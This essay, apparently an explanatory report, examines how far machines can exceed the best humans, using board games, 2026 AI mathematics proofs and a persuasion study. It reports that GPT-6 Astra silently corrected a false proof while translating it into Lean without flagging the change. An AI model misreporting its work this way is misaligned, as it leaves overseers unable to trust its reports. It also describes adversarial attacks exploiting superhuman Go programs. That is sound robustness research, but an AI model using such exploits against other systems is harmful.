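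But the parody works because readers already know that large machines, such as ships, exist. Nobody has a comparable example of a mind far beyond all humans, so the parody is no evidence that one is possible. Measures of size also tend to increase together, since a machine ten times as tall as a person is usually heavier and wider as well. Abilities are correlated to some extent among people, but may not be in machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that they won't be, and the parody does not refute that prediction.

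It also does not answer their point that, without an agreed scale, a single figure for headroom in general ability has no definite meaning. The claim that machines could exceed the best humans makes sense only task by task. That may be enough for the arguments about risk, because they do not require a machine to be better at everything. As Kaura argues, what counts is performance on the problems that matter for changing the world, though nobody knows exactly which those are.

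### Whether improvements get too hard to find

Even if much better minds are possible, someone has to discover how to build them. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy ones go first, and each catch takes longer than the last. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad thinks AIs doing research would face the same slowdown, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

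He also argues that growth in inputs, such as transistor counts, overstates progress in machine intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In games, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has improved performance linearly at best.

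Thorstad criticizes an argument from genius that Chalmers uses to support his proportionality thesis. Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person and says that the difference between them was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single moment, the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer. The first reply seems decisive. The second depends on what "intelligence" means, but it shows that a famous design is weak evidence about its designer's intelligence.

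Thorstad mainly argues against an intelligence explosion. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine needs 7.5 months to become twice as intelligent, but after 17.9 months it is already 1,000 times as intelligent as at the start, and the curve has no upper limit as it nears month 18. Machines could surpass the best human without anything like this growth, perhaps over a century of steady work. Thorstad says that falling productivity may be no great threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people know.

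Walsh's history of chips can also support the other side. Chips improved at the same pace for four decades, even as research productivity fell 18-fold, because companies spent more and more on research. If machines can do research, and people can copy them, the number of researchers could grow much faster than it did in the chip industry. Linear gains are not necessarily small, either. Walsh remarks that exponential growth looks linear on a logarithmic scale. Elo ratings are such a scale. Every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

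### Estimates of the distance

A simple model shows when growth in the number of researchers outpaces the increasing difficulty of the problems. Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Whenever they double the efficiency of their software, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

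If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about 6 times as long as the first. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% more time than the last, and ten take about 25 times as long as the first. Thorstad in effect expects r to be low, or to become low soon. In either case the improvement would continue forever, which no real improvement can do, so any forecast of how far software could go needs a separate assumption about where the limits are.

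*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, is the most detailed attempt to estimate how fast and how far better software alone could advance AI. Its model combines the initial boost from automating AI research, how quickly returns diminish, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. It gives a probability of about 60% that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into one.

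The distance to the limits is the weakest of these inputs. In an online discussion of the work, one of the researchers said they had asked various people how software might become more efficient than the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then asked others to review the answers. The researcher called the estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much larger than the model allowed for, which would make dramatic outcomes more likely. A wider range should also make small distances more likely. The model also measures efficiency, meaning how much computing power a given level of performance takes. Greater efficiency allows more copies, as in the multiplying claim, but it is a further assumption that it also produces much better thinking.

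The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines a superintelligence in its December 2025 forecasting model as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The definition compares abilities task by task, so it avoids most of the problems with measuring intelligence on a single scale.

However, each task still needs its own scale. Suppose the best professional in some field produces ten times as much as the median one. Measured in units of the median professional's output, the gap between them is 9 and twice the gap is 18, so a superintelligence produces 28 units, or 2.8 times as much as the best human. Measured as a ratio, the gap is a factor of 10 and twice the gap is a factor of 100, so a superintelligence produces 100 times as much as the best human. Under the same definition,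 the choice of scale changes the answer by a factor of more than 30.

The human range is also an odd measure for a machine. If people differ mainly in their harmful mutations, as Grace suggests, twice the human gap is just a convenient round number. No machine could meet the definition on a task with too little room for improvement, such as sorting, where von Neumann left less than 3% to gain.

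## Checkers, chess and Go: how far machines passed the champions

Few intellectual tasks have a proven limit like the one for sorting. Board games are the next best test because the rules stay the same, many people try very hard to play well, and anyone can count the results. Programs have surpassed the best humans in checkers, chess and Go, so we can see how much room the champions had to improve.

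### Checkers

Marion Tinsley was probably the best checkers player who ever lived. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch et al., 2007) reports that he lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. In 1992 he defended his world title against Chinook, a program that Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta had begun three years earlier. Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. They drew the first six games of their 1994 rematch before Tinsley withdrew because he was ill. He died eight months later, so nobody found out which of them was better. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player.

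Schaeffer's group also wanted to know how a game ends if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, too many to examine one by one, so they worked from both ends. They began with single-piece positions, where the result is obvious, then used those to work out every position with two pieces, then three, and so on up to ten. This gave them the exact result of 39 trillion positions. Other programs searched forward from the opening until they reached those positions. They could skip many lines of play because one good reply is enough to show that a player can hold a draw. The search covered roughly 10^14 positions, or about one in five million.

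The result was a draw, as grandmasters had believed for decades. The group now had a program that never loses. In Discover's *the next jump in artificial intelligence*, Schaeffer says that no human can ever beat the program, but a person who played perfectly could draw.

The proof also implies that Tinsley made a mistake in each of his very few losses, since perfect play never loses. He surely made other mistakes that his opponents missed, and a perfect opponent would have exploited more of them than Chinook did. But a player who almost always draws against the strongest opponents available can't improve his results against them by much. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the main lines of the proof with published human analysis and found only unimportant errors in the analysis.

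Human players had explored only part of the game, though. In one ten-piece position, a player can force a win, but it takes 279 moves, counting both sides. No person could work that out at the board. So there is a lot of room to play better than people in strange checkers positions, but very little in the games people actually play.

### Chess

If chess players A and B have Elo ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

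E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5.

The highest rating any human has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. The list of a championship for chess programs put Stockfish 15, a free program from 2022, at about 3620, and later versions are stronger. For a gap of 700 points the formula gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−700/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.018) ≈ 0.98.

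In 100 games, the human would score about two points, perhaps from four draws and no wins. AI Impacts takes 800 as a beginner's rating, so the engine's lead over Carlsen is roughly a third of his lead over a beginner.

The figure of 700 is uncertain because the two ratings come from separate pools of players. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating wouldn't change the predictions for games between engines. Humans and engines have to play each other to be rated on one scale, and the best humans now rarely play serious games against engines. The world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to the program Deep Fritz in 2006, and there has been little reason to repeat the experiment. But the conclusion would hold even if the figure were far off, since an engine with a lead of only 500 points would still score 95%.

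Handicap games give a rough check on how far chess programs have passed the best players. According to a comment in the forum thread *The Reign of Ke Jie*, Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's top ten players, played a match against the program Komodo with a handicap in his favour in each game. He drew three and lost one.

Nobody knows how much further chess programs could go, because chess, with something like 10^44 possible positions, hasn't been solved. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan estimated the rating of perfect play by measuring how much players of each rating worsen their position per move, according to an engine, and extending the trend to a player who never does. He got about 3600, almost exactly the rating the engine list gave Stockfish 15. But Stockfish 15 can't be perfect, since its successors beat it. Regan's estimate depended on an engine much weaker than today's,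 which could not detect mistakes that it would make itself.

A more basic difficulty is that perfect play can't be rated much higher than a player who rarely loses to it, however many inferior moves that player makes. Most experts think that perfect chess is a draw. If they are right, and an engine draws nine games in ten against a perfect player and loses the tenth, the perfect player scores 0.9 × ½ + 0.1 = 0.55, which is a lead of only 35 points under the Elo formula. If the engine loses one game in a hundred and draws the rest, the lead is about 3 points. Likewise, if a perfect opponent had beaten Tinsley in one game out of ten, about twice as often as Chinook did, and drawn the rest, Tinsley would have been 35 points below the maximum.

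So a player rated close to the maximum has little left to gain in results, but may still have much to learn about the game.

### What Go professionals expected

Go experts estimated how far they were from perfect play, and programs later tested those estimates. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, so the gap can be expressed as the number of extra stones the best human would need for an even match against a perfect player.

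Professionals usually said they would need two handicap stones against God, according to Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods*. Go Seigen, perhaps the greatest player of the twentieth century, and Lee Sedol, one of the best of the early twenty-first, both said two. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005) discusses a passage from a book by Bruce Wilcox, which says that most estimates put God three ranks above the top professionals, and that one professional would not bet his life on a game with fewer than four stones. These figures are compatible, since someone betting his life wants much better odds than an even match. In the forum thread *How much stronger can AI be?*, a player recalls, without giving a source, that Shin Jin-seo, now the world's top player, thought he was three stones from perfect and would bet everything he had on four.

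Brian, a contributor to a computer Go mailing list, tried to calculate the answer. Black won about 53% of professional games. If professionals almost never made mistakes, he argued, the side with the theoretical advantage would win far more often than that. He inferred that they make a mistake on about 9% of their moves, or a dozen times per game. At two points per mistake and six points per handicap stone, that comes to 12 × 2/6 = 4 stones. Today's programs value a two-stone handicap at about 18 points, or nine per stone. At that rate, Brian's 24 points would be fewer than three stones.

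Professionals were much worse at judging the machine. In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. After studying those games, professionals thought AlphaGo was at least two stones weaker than Lee, and Lee expected to lose one game at most. He lost the match 4–1 in March 2016. Part of their error is excusable because DeepMind had five months between the two matches to train the program further, as SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* points out.

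After that, the professionals needed the handicaps. In January 2018 Fine Art, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, gave two stones to Ke Jie, then one of the world's best players, and beat him in 77 moves. According to the International Go Federation's *Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones handicap*, Fine Art had won 30 of its 34 recent games against professionals with the same handicap.

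| Year | Handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25 to 30 stones for the program | Strong human players still won |
| 2008 | 9 stones for the program | MoGo beat a professional |
| By 2014 | 4 stones for the program | Programs had beaten top professionals |
| 2016 | None | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| 2018 | 2 stones for the human | Fine Art won 30 of 34 games |
| 2026 | 2 stones for the human | Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 |

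Shin Jin-seo's July 2026 match against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world, is the best test so far. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that before the match, Shin said humans can't beat AI in an even game, but that a three-stone handicap would give him the advantage. He chose to play with two stones, and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) mentions analysts who thought even six might be necessary.

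KataGo's unusual second move in the first game made Shin's month of preparation useless, and he lost. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. In Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), Shin says that 20 seconds is still enough for the program to find its best move every time. He adds that he had never won a practice game with two stones, even against weaker settings.

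Three games is a small sample. If Shin's real chance of winning with two stones were only 30% per game, he would still win at least two out of three about 22% of the time. He says he isn't confident of winning consistently with two stones. But the result makes six stones look like far too pessimistic an estimate of the handicap he needs against today's programs, and it contradicts Go Magic's claim that top players can't beat an AI with two.

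The best human seems to need a handicap of two or three stones against the best program, which is close to what the old professionals said they would need against a perfect player. Their estimate was probably somewhat low, because KataGo isn't perfect and a better player could presumably give a larger handicap, but there is no sign that it was wildly wrong.

### The same gap in points and in wins

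Without a two-stone handicap, the best human Go players have practically no chance against top programs. An improved AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against top professionals around the end of 2016. In May 2018 the program Golaxy played 41 leading players and lost only to Xie Ke.

The two descriptions fit together because tiny losses add up. Shin started the third game about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so he lost 7 points to KataGo over his roughly 110 moves, or 0.06 points per move. In the second game he lost about 14 points over some 145 moves, or 0.1 per move. This is only a rough guide, since both sides would play differently in an even game, but a deficit of 7 or 14 points loses an even game as surely as a deficit of 50. A contributor to *Human level far below the optimum*, a forum discussion, imagines a player more than 1000 Elo points below perfection to whom a perfect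 player still couldn't give a one-stone handicap. He would call that player close to perfect, although someone who looked only at results would call the player hopeless.

The right measure depends on how the task is rewarded. A small advantage earns little extra if the reward depends on the quality of the work, but it earns almost all of the reward if that goes to whoever ranks highest, as with tenured posts.

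According to a later comment in *How much stronger can AI be?*, a strictly perfect player might be bad at giving handicaps. If it gave five stones, every move it could make would lose to a perfect reply. It might therefore play to lose by a small margin, when a bolder player could win by waiting for a human mistake. Shin noticed something like this in KataGo, which doesn't take desperate risks when behind, and he planned around it. A program trained specifically to give handicaps to humans might do better than KataGo did, so two stones may understate the handicap a machine could give him.

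### AlphaGo Zero and what people learned

AlphaGo had first learned from 30 million positions in games between strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), began with nothing but the rules. It used a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to estimate how promising each move was and who was likely to win. Training repeated the same cycle:

1. A search used the network's estimates to explore the most promising continuations, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
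2. The program played whole games against itself in this way.
3. DeepMind's software adjusted the network so that it better predicted the moves the search had chosen and the winners of the games.
4. The better network then guided the next round of searches.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5185, compared with 3739 for the version that defeated Lee. Taken literally, that gap means the older version would score about one point in 4000 games against the larger network, although both ratings depend mostly on games between programs.

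AlphaGo Zero had no human games to imitate, and nothing in its training distinguished the level of the best human from any other level. This matters for the claim that machines can exceed humans, because a learner that only imitates human games has no obvious way to play much better than the humans it copies.

Some evidence supports the objection that the program is only a faster thinker than Lee, not a better one, in which case it would illustrate the multiplying claim. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says KataGo can consider 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, and AlphaGo Zero's network without search was over 2000 points weaker than the full program. People also play better with more time. BobMyers assumed that professionals who analyse a finished game together find a clear win for the loser half the time. That would raise a win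 rate of 50% to 75%, which he took to be worth about 1.5 stones. Another contributor, who had watched many such analyses on Japanese television, thought that half was far too high.

But speed can't be the whole explanation. SMARTmania notes that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. AlphaGo won because it was good at choosing which positions to examine, a skill people would call insight in a human player.

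People were able to learn some of what put the programs ahead of the champions. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and three co-authors (2023) used a program to grade more than 5.8 million moves by Go professionals from 1950 to 2021. The moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared, and players tried new moves more often. One weakness of this grading is that players can score well by copying the moves a similar program favours, whether or not they understand them. Shin Jin-seo's moves match the AI's suggestion 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026).

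The handicap results also suggest that top players have improved. Professionals won only 4 of 34 games with two stones in 2018, and Shin won 2 of 3 in 2026, though he is better than most of those professionals and had much more time than online games allow. The commentator Park Jung-sang, quoted by The Korea Times, thought that even three stones would have been difficult without ten years of learning from programs. If he is right, the best players of 2015 were some way below what a human brain can do at Go, despite centuries of professional study.

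### How long the programs took

Programs took decades to move from ordinary play to championship play in these games, which suggests that the gap between an ordinary person and a genius is not small in engineering terms. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 40 years to go from a rating of 1300 to 2800. Checkers programs also took about 40 years, from one that could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952 to Chinook in 1994. Go programs covered most of the human range in about 25 years. Language models have moved through parts of the human range much faster, so these times may not apply to them.

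Progress also continued after programs reached the level of the champions. In chess, a gain of 1500 points in 40 years is about 37 points a year. From Deep Blue, which was roughly level with the world champion in 1997, to Stockfish 15 in 2022, programs gained about 800 points in 25 years, or 32 a year. Since ratings from separate pools are hard to compare, these rates are practically the same. In Go, progress sped up, if anything. Programs still needed a four-stone handicap against top professionals in 2014, but by 2018 they were giving the professionals two stones. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had invented the search method behind the best programs of the time, guessed that it might take another ten years for a program to beat a professional without a handicap, but it took about a year and a half.

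This is fairly good evidence, at least for games, against Bengio's suggestion that some wall stops humans and machines at about the same place. No such wall appeared in checkers, chess or Go, even though the three games reward rather different skills.

### How amateurs beat superhuman programs

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a serious weakness in KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how they trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at settings strong enough to beat any human, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker.

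The trick is roughly to let KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring, and then to slowly surround the ring from outside. KataGo keeps rating its position as almost won until the ring can't be saved, and then it loses a huge number of stones at once. A competent human would see the danger many moves earlier. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer. The attack also worked on other top programs, even though it had never been trained against them.

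KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In a follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds in which attacker and defender each train against the other, and a different kind of neural network. The defences worked against the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat each defended program in most games, often with another version of the ring.

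The earlier results still hold despite these newer ones. Professionals who play normally lose to KataGo in even games, and the reports of Shin's two wins describe a long standard opening and a well-defended lead, not a ring. But the newer results show that the programs are better than every human in the positions that usually arise, not in every possible position. They also show that the programs are still some way from perfect play and could themselves be surpassed, since a perfect player would never fall for this.

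Games also give machines other advantages. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million practice games would take a person playing ten a day more than 1300 years. It could play them in three days because a game of Go happens entirely inside the computer, and the rules determine exactly who won. A program that designs drugs has no such quick way to check whether a drug works. So it is easier to discover how far machines can surpass people in Go than in medicine, even if medicine has more room for improvement beyond human ability.

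### Which tasks have headroom

The gap between machines and champions differs across the three games. In checkers, Tinsley had almost no room to improve. The best chess players are far behind the engines, but can often draw when given a modest handicap. In Go, the best player's moves are nearly as good as the program's, yet he loses almost every even game.

The size of a game isn't enough to explain how far machines passed the champions. Go has about 2 × 10^170 possible positions, vastly more than chess, which has vastly more than checkers. But Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps, can have as many positions as anyone likes, and a patient child can still play it perfectly by following a short rule published in 1901. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore separate the number of positions from the difficulty of choosing a good move. To leave room for machines to surpass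 human champions, a game seems to need both too many cases for anyone to work through and no simple rule that makes working through them unnecessary.

How much small mistakes affect the result probably matters too. A slightly bad move in checkers or chess usually still leaves the game drawn. Go almost never ends in a draw under modern rules, and a player can win by half a point, so small losses over a hundred moves decide the game. If so, the most room to improve on human results should be in work that involves a long series of difficult judgements, where errors build up and nobody can correct them. Running a military campaign may be like that. Proving a theorem is less so, since mathematicians can fix the mistakes they find before publishing.

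That is a guess, and three games can't confirm it. Go has the most positions, the longest games and the least tolerance for error, so it would rank first whichever of these features mattered.

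## Current AI systems compared with the best humans

Between September and November 2026, AI companies and their staff announced proofs of several statements that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, although theorem proving had looked like work in which machines would gain only a modest lead. They used language models, which learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote, so these models started from a huge stock of human work, unlike AlphaGo Zero.

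A machine that finds a new proof has done something no person had done before. This doesn't yet show that it thinks better than the best people, because a large team of good mathematicians might have found the same proof with enough time. The multiplying claim would explain such a proof as well as the exceeding claim would.

### The famous problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven mathematical problems. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. Another concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down after a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

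On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, produced by an unreleased OpenAI model, that a smooth fluid flow can break down. In the proof, a smooth force pushes a fluid that was at rest, and a vortex spirals inward and spins faster as its core shrinks. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the model to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems on 1 September. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company "didn't expect it to solve any". The effort grew from about 100 agents, each an AI working on its own, to as many as 10,000 at once. They worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages.

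OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. The first was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how long waves can stay tightly focused. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026), the company says the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a turning needle can sweep out, in any number of dimensions. The second was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any program can solve certain logic puzzles. For the third, OpenAI said its model had made Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, mathematically rigorous, which is half of another Clay problem.

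On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. If it is true, the number of primes below any given point differs as little as possible from the value given by a known formula. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that a fluid can break down even without an outside force.

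### What the checks cover

Few people could check arguments this long by reading them, so the teams supplied versions in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Software checks each step of a Lean proof and rejects any that doesn't follow. But someone still has to confirm that the top of the file correctly states the original problem, and Lean can't show that the code matches the written argument.

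Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how easily code can differ from the text it is meant to translate. Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a false proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change. Lean accepted the resulting code, which confirmed the claim even though the original proof was still wrong.

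Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. In one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five and reaches its bound by a different calculation. In another, both the bound and the argument for it differ. They don't claim the paper is wrong, only that the code is no evidence that it is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So the theorem is very probably true, but the paper still needs ordinary review.

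The Riemann proof has the best support. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library certified the statement and the proof one day after the announcement. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's own wording of the hypothesis, and separate programs then rechecked the proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist James Maynard, who was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. The proof is about 17 million lines long, so someone who read a line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 24 years to finish it.

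A committee of five physicists led by the Nobel laureate David Gross checked whether about a million lines of code corresponded to the real Yang–Mills problem. They said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The accompanying written proof is 1,147 pages long and was not yet public when they gave their verdict. The committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

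| Problem | What the proof claims | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | A smooth flow can break down | Code passes, but differs from the paper |
| Local smoothing conjecture | True in all dimensions | Code and paper public; experts studying them |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | False | Code and paper public; three specialists leading a review |
| Yang–Mills, first half | The theory is mathematically sound | Five physicists satisfied with the code |
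| Riemann hypothesis | True | Lean specialists certified statement and proof |
| Navier–Stokes, no outside force | A smooth flow can still break down | None reported in the first days |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis also matters here because it is a claim about how much methods can improve. Roughly, the hypothesis is that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle with n yes-or-no unknowns must grow like 2^(cn), for some fixed c greater than zero. If that is false, there are methods whose time grows only like 2^(n/100), or even more slowly. A machine 1,000 times as fast could then handle about 1,000 more unknowns in the same time, compared with only about ten if the time doubled with every unknown. Most experts had believed the hypothesis, so the disproof, if it holds, is a reason to be wary of conjectured limits on what better methods can do. Dir.bg notes that the disproof would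 not automatically make practical problems easier. Two of the leaders of the review, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, proposed the hypothesis.

### More thinking or better thinking

The agents in the Navier–Stokes search wrote about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or very roughly 100 billion words. A person whose inner speech ran at three words a second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,600 years to produce as much. At that rate, 50 mathematicians working on nothing else would need about 90 years, roughly as long as the problem had been open.

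This comparison is crude, since much mathematical thought isn't verbal and most of the agents' output was probably dead ends. But it shows that the machines needn't have been better than good mathematicians to succeed. They may have done a few thousand years of competent work in four days, which would strongly confirm the multiplying claim but wouldn't be evidence for the exceeding claim.

There is also a dispute about how much of the work the machine did. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its effort only after receiving information about their work. He asked whether the company had trained the model on their Codex sessions, and says he got no answer. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from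 their use of its products helped improve its models. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that the company denies all the allegations about the proof's origins. If an important idea did reach the model in this way, the proof is weaker evidence of what the agents could do unaided.

The Yang–Mills result looks even more like ordinary genius in greater quantity. It extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that he saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, which was just very complicated. He believes ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. The new proof doesn't address the other half of the Clay problem, which is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten knows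 of no similar groundwork for that, and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". If a machine found one soon, that would be much better evidence of thinking beyond the human level.

The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case to explain by quantity alone. Many of the best mathematicians of the past 167 years thought about it, so lack of time is a weaker explanation than usual. Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. He admits that he isn't yet expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

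So Claude went beyond one professional mathematician in areas he knew less well, while he chose the direction. Some of that advantage could come from breadth of knowledge, since few people have mastered every field the proof draws on. International Business Times reports that a rival human proof appeared on the same day. If that proof held up, it would show that people were by then able to solve the problem without Claude. Even so, the Riemann proof is the best evidence so far that an AI system can contribute mathematics the best people had failed to find. It is unclear how much better Claude's thinking was than theirs, and it may remain unclear until people understand the argument.

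Maynard found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. A proof can be hard to follow because its ideas are deep or because nobody has yet tidied up millions of lines of routine steps, so difficulty in understanding this one isn't a sign of superhuman insight.

### Persuasion

Most work can't be checked as conclusively as mathematics, so persuasion is a better guide to messier tasks. It may also matter more for arguments about risk. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 15 minutes with an AI or a person trying to change their mind, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted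 with an AI about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

These opponents were strong and had good reason to try. The tournament had 1,154 entrants, and only about the best tenth got an invitation. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only about one point,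 which could easily be chance.

No individual was clearly more persuasive than the AI. The researchers made 318 estimates of how persuasive particular people were, and the highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

The study's most informative experiment limited the AI to human length and speed. Debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and took about 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

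If anything, that comparison favored the AI. It wrote about 55 words a turn over an average of 6.4 turns, while the coached debaters wrote about 59 words a turn over 4.7, so the AI wrote roughly a quarter more per conversation. The comparison provides no evidence that the AI chose better arguments than a champion debater.

The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how many factual claims it can fit into a conversation. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted almost exactly how far opinions moved. Once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for that number, it made no clear difference whether the persuader was a person or an AI. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their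 partner was making things up.

The AI surpassed the best human by doing work of about the same standard much faster. This supports the multiplying claim in a field where many people would have expected talent to matter more than typing speed. Slowing the AI down tests whether speed explains the result, but it doesn't give a fairer measure of what people will face, because speed is part of the task in a text conversation.

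The same figures allow a rough comparison with the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence, which requires an AI to lead the best human by twice as much as the best human leads the median professional. If the canvassers' average represents the median professional, the best individual is 9.9 − 6.9 = 3.0 points ahead, so a superintelligence would need to lead that individual by 6.0 points. The AI leads by 13.9 − 9.9 = 4.0 points. The statistical method pulls individual estimates towards the average, so the best person's true figure may be higher and the AI's lead smaller.

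Canvassers' main skill is getting people to act, and the AI beat them at that too in the last experiment. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, compared with 21.3 pence for talking to the AI. However, the canvassers had to work by text with strangers, and the study didn't include experienced negotiators or politicians.

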